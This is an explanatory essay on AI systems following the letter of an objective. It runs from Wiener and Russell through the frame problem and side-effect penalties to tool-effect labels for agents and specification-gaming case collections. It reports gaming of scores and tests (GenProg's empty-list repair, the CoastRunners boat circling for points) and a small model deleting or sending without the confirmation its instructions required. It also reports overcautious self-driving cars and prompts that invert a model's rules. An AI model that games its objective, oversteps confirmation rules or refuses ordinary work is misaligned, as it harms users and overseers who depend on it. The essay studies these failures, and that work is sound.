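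In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that people usually get by without stating their purposes perfectly because they work in stages, compare each result with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it finishes. Wiener said he would hate to be on the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also doubted that fail-safe devices would give enough protection. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself when it breaks because they know pumps can burst, but they can't design for a danger that nobody has recognized.

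Wiener thought some managers would want a machine that obeyed like a genie anyway. He called them gadget worshipers and said they admired machines for never talking back. The physicists in "Little Lost Robot" share this preference. One complains that the Nestor robots do everything you ask but tell you when they think you're wrong, even though that warning is what a wisher most needs.

Wiener's engineering argument is stronger than his use of folktales. He called magic "singularly literal-minded" and cited "The Monkey's Paw" and the tale of the fisherman and the jinni from the *Thousand and One Nights*. But the fisherman hasn't wished for anything, and the jinni threatens him because he has sworn to kill whoever frees him. The engineering argument doesn't depend on the tales, but it does depend on a distinction that Wiener tends to blur, between a badly stated purpose and a machine that is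 too fast to correct. With a slow enough machine, the bottle maker could have given the same bad order and lost only a few crates.

### The King Midas problem

Stuart Russell, who had earlier treated Midas, the genie and the apprentice as one story, quoted Wiener's warning in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and called the danger the King Midas problem. The more capable a machine is, the more completely it achieves the objective it was given, including whatever is wrong with it. Since any written objective will be incomplete, Russell wants designers to stop giving machines fixed ones. Quanta Magazine, in an article on his work, sets his three principles beside Asimov's laws:

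1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from human behavior.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people overrule it. In an example from the article, a robot called Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks, Harriet accepts only when the room is worth more than 0. That happens 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, so asking is worth 18. Russell and his collaborators proved that a robot in this position prefers to let the person decide unless it is certain what she would do.

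This assumes that Harriet knows what she wants. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 18 − 26e, and Robbie should book without asking once e passes about 31%. Hawthorne's Midas was sure of his wish when the stranger questioned him. Asking also takes time. In this example, Robbie will wait for an answer only if the delay reduces the value of asking by less than 8, so people may be too slow for a very fast robot to consult.

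Russell himself worries that people's behavior is too irrational to reveal what they want, and that their preferences change. A machine might deliberately change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as the humanoids did with surgery. He answers that machines should also learn which preference changes people would accept.

### Putting the stories to a language model

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) compared the decisions of fictional machines with the judgments of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a model recall key moments from 824 works, mostly science fiction, and write a question about each, with the machine's actual choice and some alternatives. In one question, HAL has killed one astronaut and must decide whether to let the other back in.

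This produced 9,056 questions. The researchers used 51 of them, from six works including "Runaround" and *2001*. Three people labeled each possible answer as desirable or not, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The researchers also gave Gemini various sets of rules, which they call constitutions, and asked it whether each answer broke them. In a harder version, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad.

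| Source of the judgments | Agreement with people | With good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | – |
| Random answers | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini with no rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The same laws, amended once by Gemini | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Asimov's laws with one round of patches scored best in the ordinary version. The patches gained nine answers out of 189 there but lost far more in the harder version. The rules that held up best in the harder version are more than 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel.

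The gap between 21.2% and 79.4% doesn't show that real machines are better behaved than fictional ones, because writers need their robots to make terrible decisions for the sake of the story. Gemini had also already been trained on these stories, and it was given a list of options to judge. An agent doing real work has no such list and has to identify for itself when a convenient next step is one its user would hate. The gain from adding rules is also uncertain, because the model without rules had to judge whether an answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question.

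Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model label the causes of bad decisions in 783 of the works. The most common was misinterpreted instructions at 14.8%, followed by cold utilitarian calculation at 14.6% and conflicting goals at 11.9%. They argue that an AI that makes trivial mistakes about what people mean is unlikely to become broadly powerful, and call this the Paperclip Paradox. Gemini's answers suggest that a model with wide knowledge can recognize the purpose of an instruction, but they don't rule out a machine that recognizes that purpose and pursues its score anyway.

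Fictional robots differ most from language models in how rules bind them. In Asimov's stories, the robots' makers build the laws into the brain, so telling Speedy to swap good and bad would not have changed the First Law. A language model may receive its rules as text in a prompt, and other text can weaken them, as the table shows. Language models are also much better with idioms than Nestor 10, which hid because somebody told it to get lost.

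Speedy's muddle is more familiar, because training gives a model many tendencies of different strengths, such as helpfulness and caution, and how a user phrases a request can change which one prevails. HAL's position is common too, since the company that deployed an agent and the person using it may give it different instructions. Self-driving cars can be overcautious, like the robots that dragged physicists out of harmless rays. The Stanford researcher Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine that she had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag.

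## Why did early AI programs overlook what they were not told about?

Many programmers in the 1960s stored an AI program's knowledge as sentences of formal logic and had the program prove that a plan would work. A proof can use only what those sentences state or imply, so the programmers had to write down even obvious facts. In "Runaround", nobody has to tell the robot Speedy that walking to the selenium pool will leave the pool where it is, but programmers had to state facts like this for their programs.

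A logical description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969, when they tried to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialing it. The proof failed until they added that looking up a number doesn't make the caller's telephone disappear or move the other person out of the house. They called the general difficulty the frame problem.

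### Counting what stays the same

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program has one rule that gives an object's color after somebody paints it and another that gives its position after somebody moves it. Anyone would expect a blue object in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules, because they leave open the possibility that moving it changed its color. The programmer has to add that moving an object preserves its color and that painting it preserves its position. McCarthy and Hayes called such rules frame axioms.

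In a toy world with 10 actions and 20 facts, there are 200 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 20 pairs involve a change, and the other 180, where nothing changes, each need a frame axiom. In the textbook slides *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number of axioms at roughly twice the number of actions times the number of facts, because keeping a true fact true and keeping a false fact false require separate axioms. By that estimate, the toy world needs about 400 axioms, and a world with 1,000 actions and 10,000 facts needs about 20 million. Nearly all of them would be as trivial as Brachman and Levesque's example that electing a new prime minister of Canada doesn't change an object's color.

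### The STRIPS rule

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a robot planner that works without frame axioms. Each action has a list of conditions that must hold first, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For example, before a robot can push a box from *a* to *b*, the box and the robot must both be at *a*. The planner deletes those two facts, adds that both are now at *b*, and assumes that every other fact stays the same. In the toy world, ten action descriptions replace some 400 axioms.

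Some facts depend on others. If two boxes are side by side and the robot pushes one away, the planner must also drop the fact that they are side by side. Nilsson and Fikes attached to each derived fact the basic facts it depended on, so the planner could check whether those still held.

That only works for dependencies that somebody has recorded. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), a philosopher's introduction to the frame problem, Dennett imagines planning a midnight snack under the STRIPS rule. If the definition of carrying a plate doesn't mention what is on it, the program concludes that the turkey stays in the kitchen when he carries his plate to the table. A programmer can patch the definition, but Dennett expects each patch to create new problems.

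McCarthy took a similar view in his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He thought when programs like STRIPS worked, it was because somebody had debugged their collection of facts. Adding another true fact could make such a program start drawing false conclusions, a problem AI researchers called brittleness.

### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

McCarthy preferred one general default to a list of what every action leaves unchanged. Under this default, a fact survives an action unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express this, because a default conclusion must be dropped when an exception is added, and adding a sentence to an ordinary theory never removes a conclusion. Logics in which an added sentence can remove a conclusion are called nonmonotonic. In McCarthy's version, a fact persists unless it is "abnormal" with respect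 to the action, and the reasoner assumes no more abnormalities than the other sentences require.

In February 1985, McCarthy wrote that he agreed with the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott that this kind of reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem. By October, McDermott and his colleague Steve Hanks had written a report on an example where it failed, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. They presented the example in a conference paper, *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986), but people usually cite the revised version, *Nonmonotonic logics and temporal projection* (Hanks and McDermott, 1987).

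A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. The theory has four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading a gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which is an abnormality, since being alive normally persists.
4. Whatever isn't abnormal persists.

The person ought to end up dead. But two different stories fit the axioms, with one abnormality each.

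| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded | Dead, loaded | The shot ends a life |
| Other story | Alive, loaded | Alive, unloaded | Alive, unloaded | The wait unloads the gun |

Someone who reasons forward in time gets the intended story. Nothing forces an abnormality during the loading or the wait, so the gun stays loaded, and the shot then forces one. The other story comes from reasoning backward from the assumption that nothing abnormal happens at the shot. The person then survives, so the gun wasn't loaded when it was fired. Since it was loaded before the wait, it must have become unloaded during it.

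Neither story can drop its abnormality, so the default gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It follows only that the person ends up alive or dead. Even in the intended story, the gun is still loaded after the shot, because no axiom covers the fact that firing a gun uses up the bullet.

Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, proposed assuming that abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer here. Hanks and McDermott agreed that it did, but pointed out that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. Henry Kautz, another AI researcher, described a different failure, in which you park your car in the morning and find it gone in the evening. Shoham's rule implies that it was stolen just before you came back.

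Hanks and McDermott also complained, more generally, that researchers chose a rule such as Shoham's because they already knew which conclusion they wanted, and then looked for a logical formula to match. Researchers had hoped that one simple extension of logic would produce common sense in any subject.

### Reiter's successor-state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what his subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". Instead of asking what each action leaves alone, the programmer asks, for each fact, what could make it true and what could make it false. Brachman and Levesque use the fact that an object is broken. In their world, dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and repairing an object mends it. In slightly simplified notation, one axiom covers all of this:

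```
Broken(x, after(act, now)) ⇔
      (act = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x))
   ∨  ∃b (act = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, x, now))
   ∨  (Broken(x, now) ∧ act ≠ repair(x))
```

Here after(act, now) is the situation that results from doing the action *act* in the situation *now*. In words, an object is broken after an action exactly when one of three things is true:

- The action was dropping it, and it is fragile.
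- The action was setting off a bomb next to it.
- It was already broken, and the action wasn't repairing it.

Painting isn't on the list, so painting a vase doesn't change whether it is broken. In general, a fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it already held and the action didn't make it false. Because *act* can be any action, the toy world needs only 20 of these axioms, one for each fact. It also needs 10 axioms for when each action is possible, and a few stating that different names stand for different actions.

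The same method solves the shooting problem. A gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action loaded it, or when it was already loaded and the action didn't unload it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it stays loaded and the shot kills the person.

Reiter's method depends on the list of causes being complete. Lenhart Schubert's *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* illustrates the method with the rule that a wall changes color if and only if somebody paints or wallpapers it. A program with that rule would conclude that a white wall stays white after a smoky fire. The method in this form also requires actions with definite results, so it doesn't cover tossing a coin.

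Researchers have since extended their solutions to harder cases, including simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Programmers still have to know everything that could change, though they no longer have to write out everything that stays the same.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's essay opens with a robot called R1, which has to look after itself. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room, where a time bomb is about to go off. R1 finds the key and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

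R1D1's designers build it to deduce the side effects of a plan before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. It then starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon, but the bomb explodes before it finishes.

The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to identify irrelevant consequences and ignore them. It sits outside the room doing nothing until the bomb goes off. While it sits there, the designers shout at it to act, and it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences, adding each one to a list as soon as it finds that one irrelevant.

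Of the three robots, only R1 commits a literal-genie failure, if its command was to get the battery out of the room. It gets the battery out, but the battery is destroyed, an outcome any competent person would have known to avoid. The other two robots never carry out the command.

STRIPS-style lists could have led to R1's mistake, and a better description of wagons would have fixed it. R2D1's problem is harder to fix. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that a logical system given axioms about relevance still draws useless conclusions, along with further conclusions about their irrelevance.

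More knowledge would not help either. Dennett supposes that the robot R1D1 has the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. R1D1 still has to find that probability among all the others before the bomb goes off.

Philosophers also used the name "frame problem" for this larger puzzle of how anyone picks out what matters without checking everything. McCarthy wanted to keep the name for the logicians' problem and find another for theirs. Separate names make sense, because solving one problem doesn't necessarily solve the other. For example, Reiter's axioms state compactly what an action changes, but they don't determine which of the changes are worth thinking about.

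Relevance also depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a teacup from a cupboard. The fact that it can now fill the cup matters if it is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that almost anything might be relevant to almost anything else, and called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

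People don't solve this problem perfectly either. Dennett suggests that they avoid painting themselves into corners partly by remembering stories about fools who did, and partly by checking their progress as they go.

An example from McCarthy, which Dennett quotes, shows the same difficulty in understanding a request. You give a man a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. You object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, and he replies that it doesn't rule one out. You exclude bridges, so he proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When you tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

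This man takes the wording literally and has a good imagination, so each exclusion you add blocks only the solution it names. Most people never consider the helicopter, because they know what kind of thing a puzzle is.

Current language models don't usually need to be told such things either. They don't search a store of hand-written axioms, and if you describe R1's plan to one, it will normally point out the bomb.

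### Foreseeing damage and counting it

R1 needed its battery intact, so a correct prediction would have changed its plan. Prediction doesn't help if the plan damages something the goal doesn't cover.

The standard example, a box-carrying robot with a vase in its way, comes from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared the robot with a hired worker.

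Suppose the robot has Reiter's axiom for broken things and plenty of time to think. It knows that knocking the vase over amounts to dropping it and that the vase is fragile, so it correctly predicts that taking the straight path will break the vase. It then checks this prediction against its goal, which is to have the box on the far side as soon as possible. The straight path is faster than the path around the vase, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

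Predicting a side effect is a separate problem from treating it as bad, and the frame problem concerns only prediction. A robot can also fail in the opposite way, by placing a high value on the vase but not foreseeing that its elbow will hit it.

Poor prediction and an incomplete goal need different repairs. Better axioms, better sensors or a larger model can improve prediction, but they don't fix a goal that omits the vase. Better prediction may make things worse, because an optimizer can find more ways to raise its score by sacrificing things the score omits, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Language models also sometimes take risks that they have accurately described.

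In "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), named after Asimov's law, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to make a planner take side effects into account. They added two kinds of instruction. "Don't disturb" marks a condition the planner may never make false, and "restore" marks one it may disturb along the way but should put right afterward if it can. For example, a user who asks a program to free some disk space might tell it not to disturb any file that has no backup, and to restore any folder it has to rearrange.

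A planner that predicts well can follow both instructions, but someone still has to list the conditions, and nothing protects a condition left off the list.

### Penalties for changing the world

Later researchers wanted a penalty that would protect the vase even if nobody had thought of vases. They gave the agent a score of this form:

score = task reward − λ × distance from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world to compare against, the distance measures how far the agent has moved the world from that state, and the weight λ determines how much the distance matters.

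Suppose the baseline is the room as it was at the start, and the distance is the number of things that have changed. Delivering the box is worth 10 by the straight path and 9 by the path around the vase, which takes longer. Moving the box counts as one change, and breaking the vase counts as another.

| Plan | Task reward | Changes | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
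| Straight through the vase | 10 | 2 | 9 | 4 | −10 |
| Around the vase | 9 | 1 | 8.5 | 6 | −1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.5, the robot still breaks the vase. With a weight of 3, it goes around the vase, and with a weight of 10, it does nothing, because moving the box also counts as a change. Any weight between 1 and 9 works here.

If the distance is a poor measure, there may be no such weight. If a broken vase counted for only a tenth as much as a moved box, the weight would have to exceed 10 to keep the robot from breaking the vase, but the robot would stop moving at a lower weight than that.

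The baseline can also cause problems. Suppose somebody in the room is about to eat a sandwich. A missing sandwich is another change from the room at the start, so the robot loses points no matter who caused it. With a weight of 3, going around the vase while the person eats scores 9 − 6 = 3. If taking the sandwich away first loses the robot 1 point for time, that plan scores 8 − 3 = 5. The robot therefore scores higher by interfering with the person, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

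It seems better to compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The person would have eaten the sandwich anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this baseline can fail too. In their example, an agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken. So the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which returns the world to its baseline.

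Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as a change. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison. If an agent driving along a winding road stops steering, the car will crash, so spilling coffee on the seats hardly counts as damage by comparison.

They also improved the measure of distance by basing the penalty on how many states the agent can no longer reach, or can reach less easily, instead of on the number of changes. Moving a box adds almost no penalty because the robot can carry it back. Breaking the vase adds much more because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. With this penalty, any weight over about 1 in the example above would protect the vase, and a large weight would no longer stop the robot from working.

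Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli measured lost options differently. They gave the agent extra goals that it didn't pursue, and penalized any action that changed how well it could have pursued them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from collecting keys or money it doesn't need. In later experiments with small simulated worlds, one randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce side effects.

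None of these penalties distinguishes a loss people mind from one they want. Making an omelette breaks eggs irreversibly, and so does dropping them on the floor. Somebody still has to set the penalty's weight so that the agent will cook but won't smash the crockery. The researchers tested their penalties mostly in small simulations, where a program can work out which states are reachable and what would happen if the agent did nothing. Nobody can do this for an agent working on a company's email and files.

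### Labels for what tools do

Work on language-model agents has largely replaced a penalty on the whole state of the world with simpler controls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) review several in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. Some tests compare a database before and after a task to catch changes nobody asked for. A system called Progent grants each tool call only the permissions it needs, and another, POLAR, blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to models, lets suppliers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, but the markings are only advisory.

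Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has a label for its effect and each label comes with a rule.

| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: computes something | Turning "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if you already know the answer |
| Read: looks without changing | Listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
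| Write: changes something correctable | Moving a meeting | Look at what you are about to change |
| Destructive: can't be taken back | Sending an email, deleting a meeting | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The labels depend on an action's consequences rather than on how much data it changes. Sending an email only adds one message to a mailbox, so a penalty based on the number of changed records would be small. Kovalenko and Redchych label it destructive because the recipients will have read the message.

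This approach doesn't need a baseline or a weight. Instead of calculating whether a deletion is worthwhile, the agent asks a person, who can tell a wanted loss from an unwanted one. But a rule about labels helps only if the agent follows it. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in the main test, although its instructions required confirmation for anything irreversible.

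Further training on EffectWorld raised the model's success rate on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%. But models that hadn't seen the labels learned to associate confirming with particular tool names, and they confirmed much less often in an online shop with new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. These experiments used small models, and larger ones may generalize better.

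Each EffectWorld tool also comes with a list of the records it reads and writes. The software that checks the agent's work applies the STRIPS rule by assuming that a call changes nothing else. This assumption is safe in EffectWorld because the people who wrote the lists also built the office. A real tool that deletes a file might also delete the copy on a colleague's laptop, and its supplier may not have listed that effect.

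In a 2026 census of 98,291 tools, cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, Trofimov and Novikov found that labels were common but too coarse to show what a call would do. A command line is an extreme case, because one tool can run any command. If its supplier labels it destructive, the agent has to ask permission even to list the contents of a folder, but with a milder label the agent can erase the disk without asking.

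## What did software do to the letter before language models?

Software could erase a disk without confirmation long before AI agents could run commands. In January 2015, a Linux user started Steam, Valve's program for buying and running games, and a short script deleted every file he owned, including the backups on an external drive.

### An empty folder name

The user, who posted as keyvin, had moved Steam's folder to the external drive and left a link in its old place. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), Steam then failed to start, crashed and tried to reinstall itself. Reinstalling involved clearing out the old copy. The script kept the location of Steam's folder in a variable called STEAMROOT, and this line did the clearing:

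```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The command `rm -rf` deletes files and folders without asking for confirmation. If STEAMROOT holds "/home/anna/steam", the line deletes whatever is in that folder. If STEAMROOT is empty, only the slash remains, which on Linux means the top of the whole file system, including any drives plugged in. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* noted that users can delete only files they have permission to change. The line would therefore erase their photos and documents but leave the operating system intact.

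Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the lines that set the variable. They moved into the folder containing the script and, if that worked, printed the folder's location. If the move failed, they printed nothing, and the script continued with the variable empty. GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) points out that the line above the deletion was a comment reading "Scary!", so somebody at Valve had evidently been nervous about it.

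The script executed its instructions literally. It put an empty name into a command and ran the result, without searching for ways to clear space. A person told to empty the Steam folder who couldn't find it would have come back to ask. The script lacked a check that the name wasn't empty. Three days after keyvin's report, a GamingOnLinux reader posted that check from a test version of Steam.

The check rules out only one bad name. On Windows, Steam's uninstaller deleted whichever folder the user had installed Steam in, so anyone who had installed it directly in "C:\Program Files" could lose other programs too. Such a check would not have prevented this, because the folder name was neither empty nor wrong. A reader of Hackaday's article suggested stricter tests, such as checking that the path had at least three parts and contained the word "Steam", and then probably asking the user anyway.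 A folder called "Steam" that also held personal photos would pass those tests, leaving only the question to the user as a safeguard.

### A book for $23 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new one.

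Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he worked out the cause by reloading the page. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

and n rounds multiplied it by 1.2684 to the power n. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives both prices at the first sighting, and the two factors supply the rest.

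| Rounds since first sighting | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 6 | $7.21 million | $9.16 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The tenth round matches the peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook's copy reached on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At one round a day, bordeebook's price would take about seven weeks to climb from there to $23.7 million. In *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, Anderson (2011) found the price back up to $237.19 by April 23, so whoever stepped in seems to have corrected the price but left the pricing rules alone.

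Each rule made sense on its own. Software for Amazon sellers could keep a price, say, $1 below a rival's, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Hern (2012) in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy. It had far more customer ratings than profnath, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted seller, and the 27% markup would cover buying profnath's copy to send to the customer.

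The two prices kept rising, although neither program was written to push them up. Profnath's rule already described what its owner wanted, so more exact wording wouldn't have helped. A ceiling of $500 in either program would have stopped both. Eisen says the programs lacked a "sanity check", which any human clerk would have applied well before the price reached a million dollars. Any two factors whose product is above 1 will make prices rise in the same way. If bordeebook's markup had been under 0.17%, the prices would have fallen gradually toward zero instead.

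### Searching for a high score

Unlike the Steam script and the pricing programs, an evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions. It makes many slightly different candidates, scores each one on a measure called a fitness function, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected stories from researchers whose algorithms had satisfied the fitness function without doing what the researchers intended. They think this is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises its users.

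GenProg, a tool from 2009, evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each candidate by how many tests it passed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time.

The tests required each number in the output to be no larger than the next. For the input 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 2, 3 passes, but so would a lone 7 or an empty list, which has no two numbers to compare. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. People who write tests for human programmers rarely include this requirement, because no human programmer would throw the numbers away. The failure was literal, because the empty list already passed every test and a limit would have changed nothing. Adding more tests produced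 a better repair.

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, told this story and several like it in a 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In one, a web server had a security hole in the code that accepted data from visitors. The five tests covered only other functions, such as fetching a page, so GenProg removed the server's ability to accept data. Adding a sixth test fixed the problem. Weimer compared the tool to a child who gets into the bathtub but doesn't wash, because nobody mentioned washing.

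A repair that deletes a feature can still succeed. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a GenProg repair to OpenLDAP, a program for running directories. The repair, as crude as the one to the web server, blocked an attack by removing a faulty loop, which also left the program unable to handle request tags above 127. OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so nobody lost anything.

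Karl Sims had run into the problem in 1994, when he tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. Their bodies were jointed blocks, and small neural networks moved the joints. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or move like snakes, but he got tall, stiff creatures that fell over, some of them adding a somersault.

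Taller creatures scored higher because a stiff pole's midpoint moves sideways by half the pole's length when it topples. Over ten seconds, a 10-meter pole averages half a meter per second, and a 20-meter pole averages one meter per second. Extra height raised the score at once, while walking needed limbs and a controller that worked together. This failure was literal too, because the score didn't require the creature to move by its own effort. A cap on speed would still have produced creatures that fell over, only shorter ones. Sims instead let every body settle on the ground before the clock started, so that the initial fall didn't count.

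A later researcher, Peter Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped, so he scored them on the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that stood still. He changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. These had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled headfirst, which swung the lowest block high into the air without a jump.

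### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by trial and error. An agent here is any program that learns to act for a reward, and this one had no language model. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, even though its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way.

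As an invented example, suppose a full race takes 96 seconds and hits 30 targets, while a lap of the lagoon takes 8 seconds and hits 3. In 96 seconds the agent can complete twelve laps and hit 36 targets, 20% more than in a full race, without having to learn the rest of the course.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as an example of reward shaping, which means giving small rewards along the way because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. Such rewards can change which behavior scores best, as they did here. This is a runaway case because hitting targets is part of racing well, but the agent never stopped hitting them. If each target had given a reward only once, the boat could have collected only three rewards in the lagoon and would have had to move on to get more.

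### Fifty stories and no rate

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna published a list of cases like these, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. She began with 30 examples, mostly from other people's lists, and readers sent in 20 more through a public form. She left out surprising results that still did what the designer wanted.

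One agent on the list practiced a video game inside a simulation that another program had learned, and found ways of moving that kept the monsters' fireballs from forming. Lehman and colleagues also describe a program for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, which applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Another program, playing five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, opened with a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, and forfeited.

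These last three exploited errors in a simulator or in other players' code, so repairing the software would stop them. The boat would still have circled after such repairs, because its score already worked as the game's makers had built it.

Neither collection can show how often these failures happen, because nobody counted the experiments in which the objective worked or the system merely failed. The cases aren't a representative sample either, since people send in the funny ones. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for anecdotes and picked 32 of the 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna's list drew a burst of new entries after it got publicity.

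Krakovna has also found the list useful for answering people who hear one example and reply, as they tend to, that they would just close that loophole. That reply is harder to defend after fifty examples. Lehman and colleagues likewise warn that each trick looks obvious only in hindsight.

### Is the compiler the real genie?

Some programmers argue that the only true literal genie is a compiler, which translates a program's text into instructions that a processor can run. Spoken words have no literal meaning that a listener could obey without working out what the speaker probably means, so a genie that understood the words perfectly but missed their purpose would be an odd thing to build. According to a passage quoted in *Using computers to find a cure*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, such a genie might be easier to make, but only because it would be a worse product that sold for less.

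A compiler translates code by the rules of the programming language, without any information about what the programmer intended, so the programmer has to spell out everything that a human listener would fill in. Some languages are stricter than others and reject code that hardly anyone could mean, such as adding a number to a street address. But no language can reject a command for deleting the wrong folder, because programmers often do want to delete folders.

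This describes the Steam script well. A shell runs such a script line by line without compiling it, but it has no more information about the script's purpose than a compiler would. The description covers only half of what happened with GenProg. The computer checked the order of the numbers exactly as the testers had coded the check, but a search also found an answer they had never imagined.

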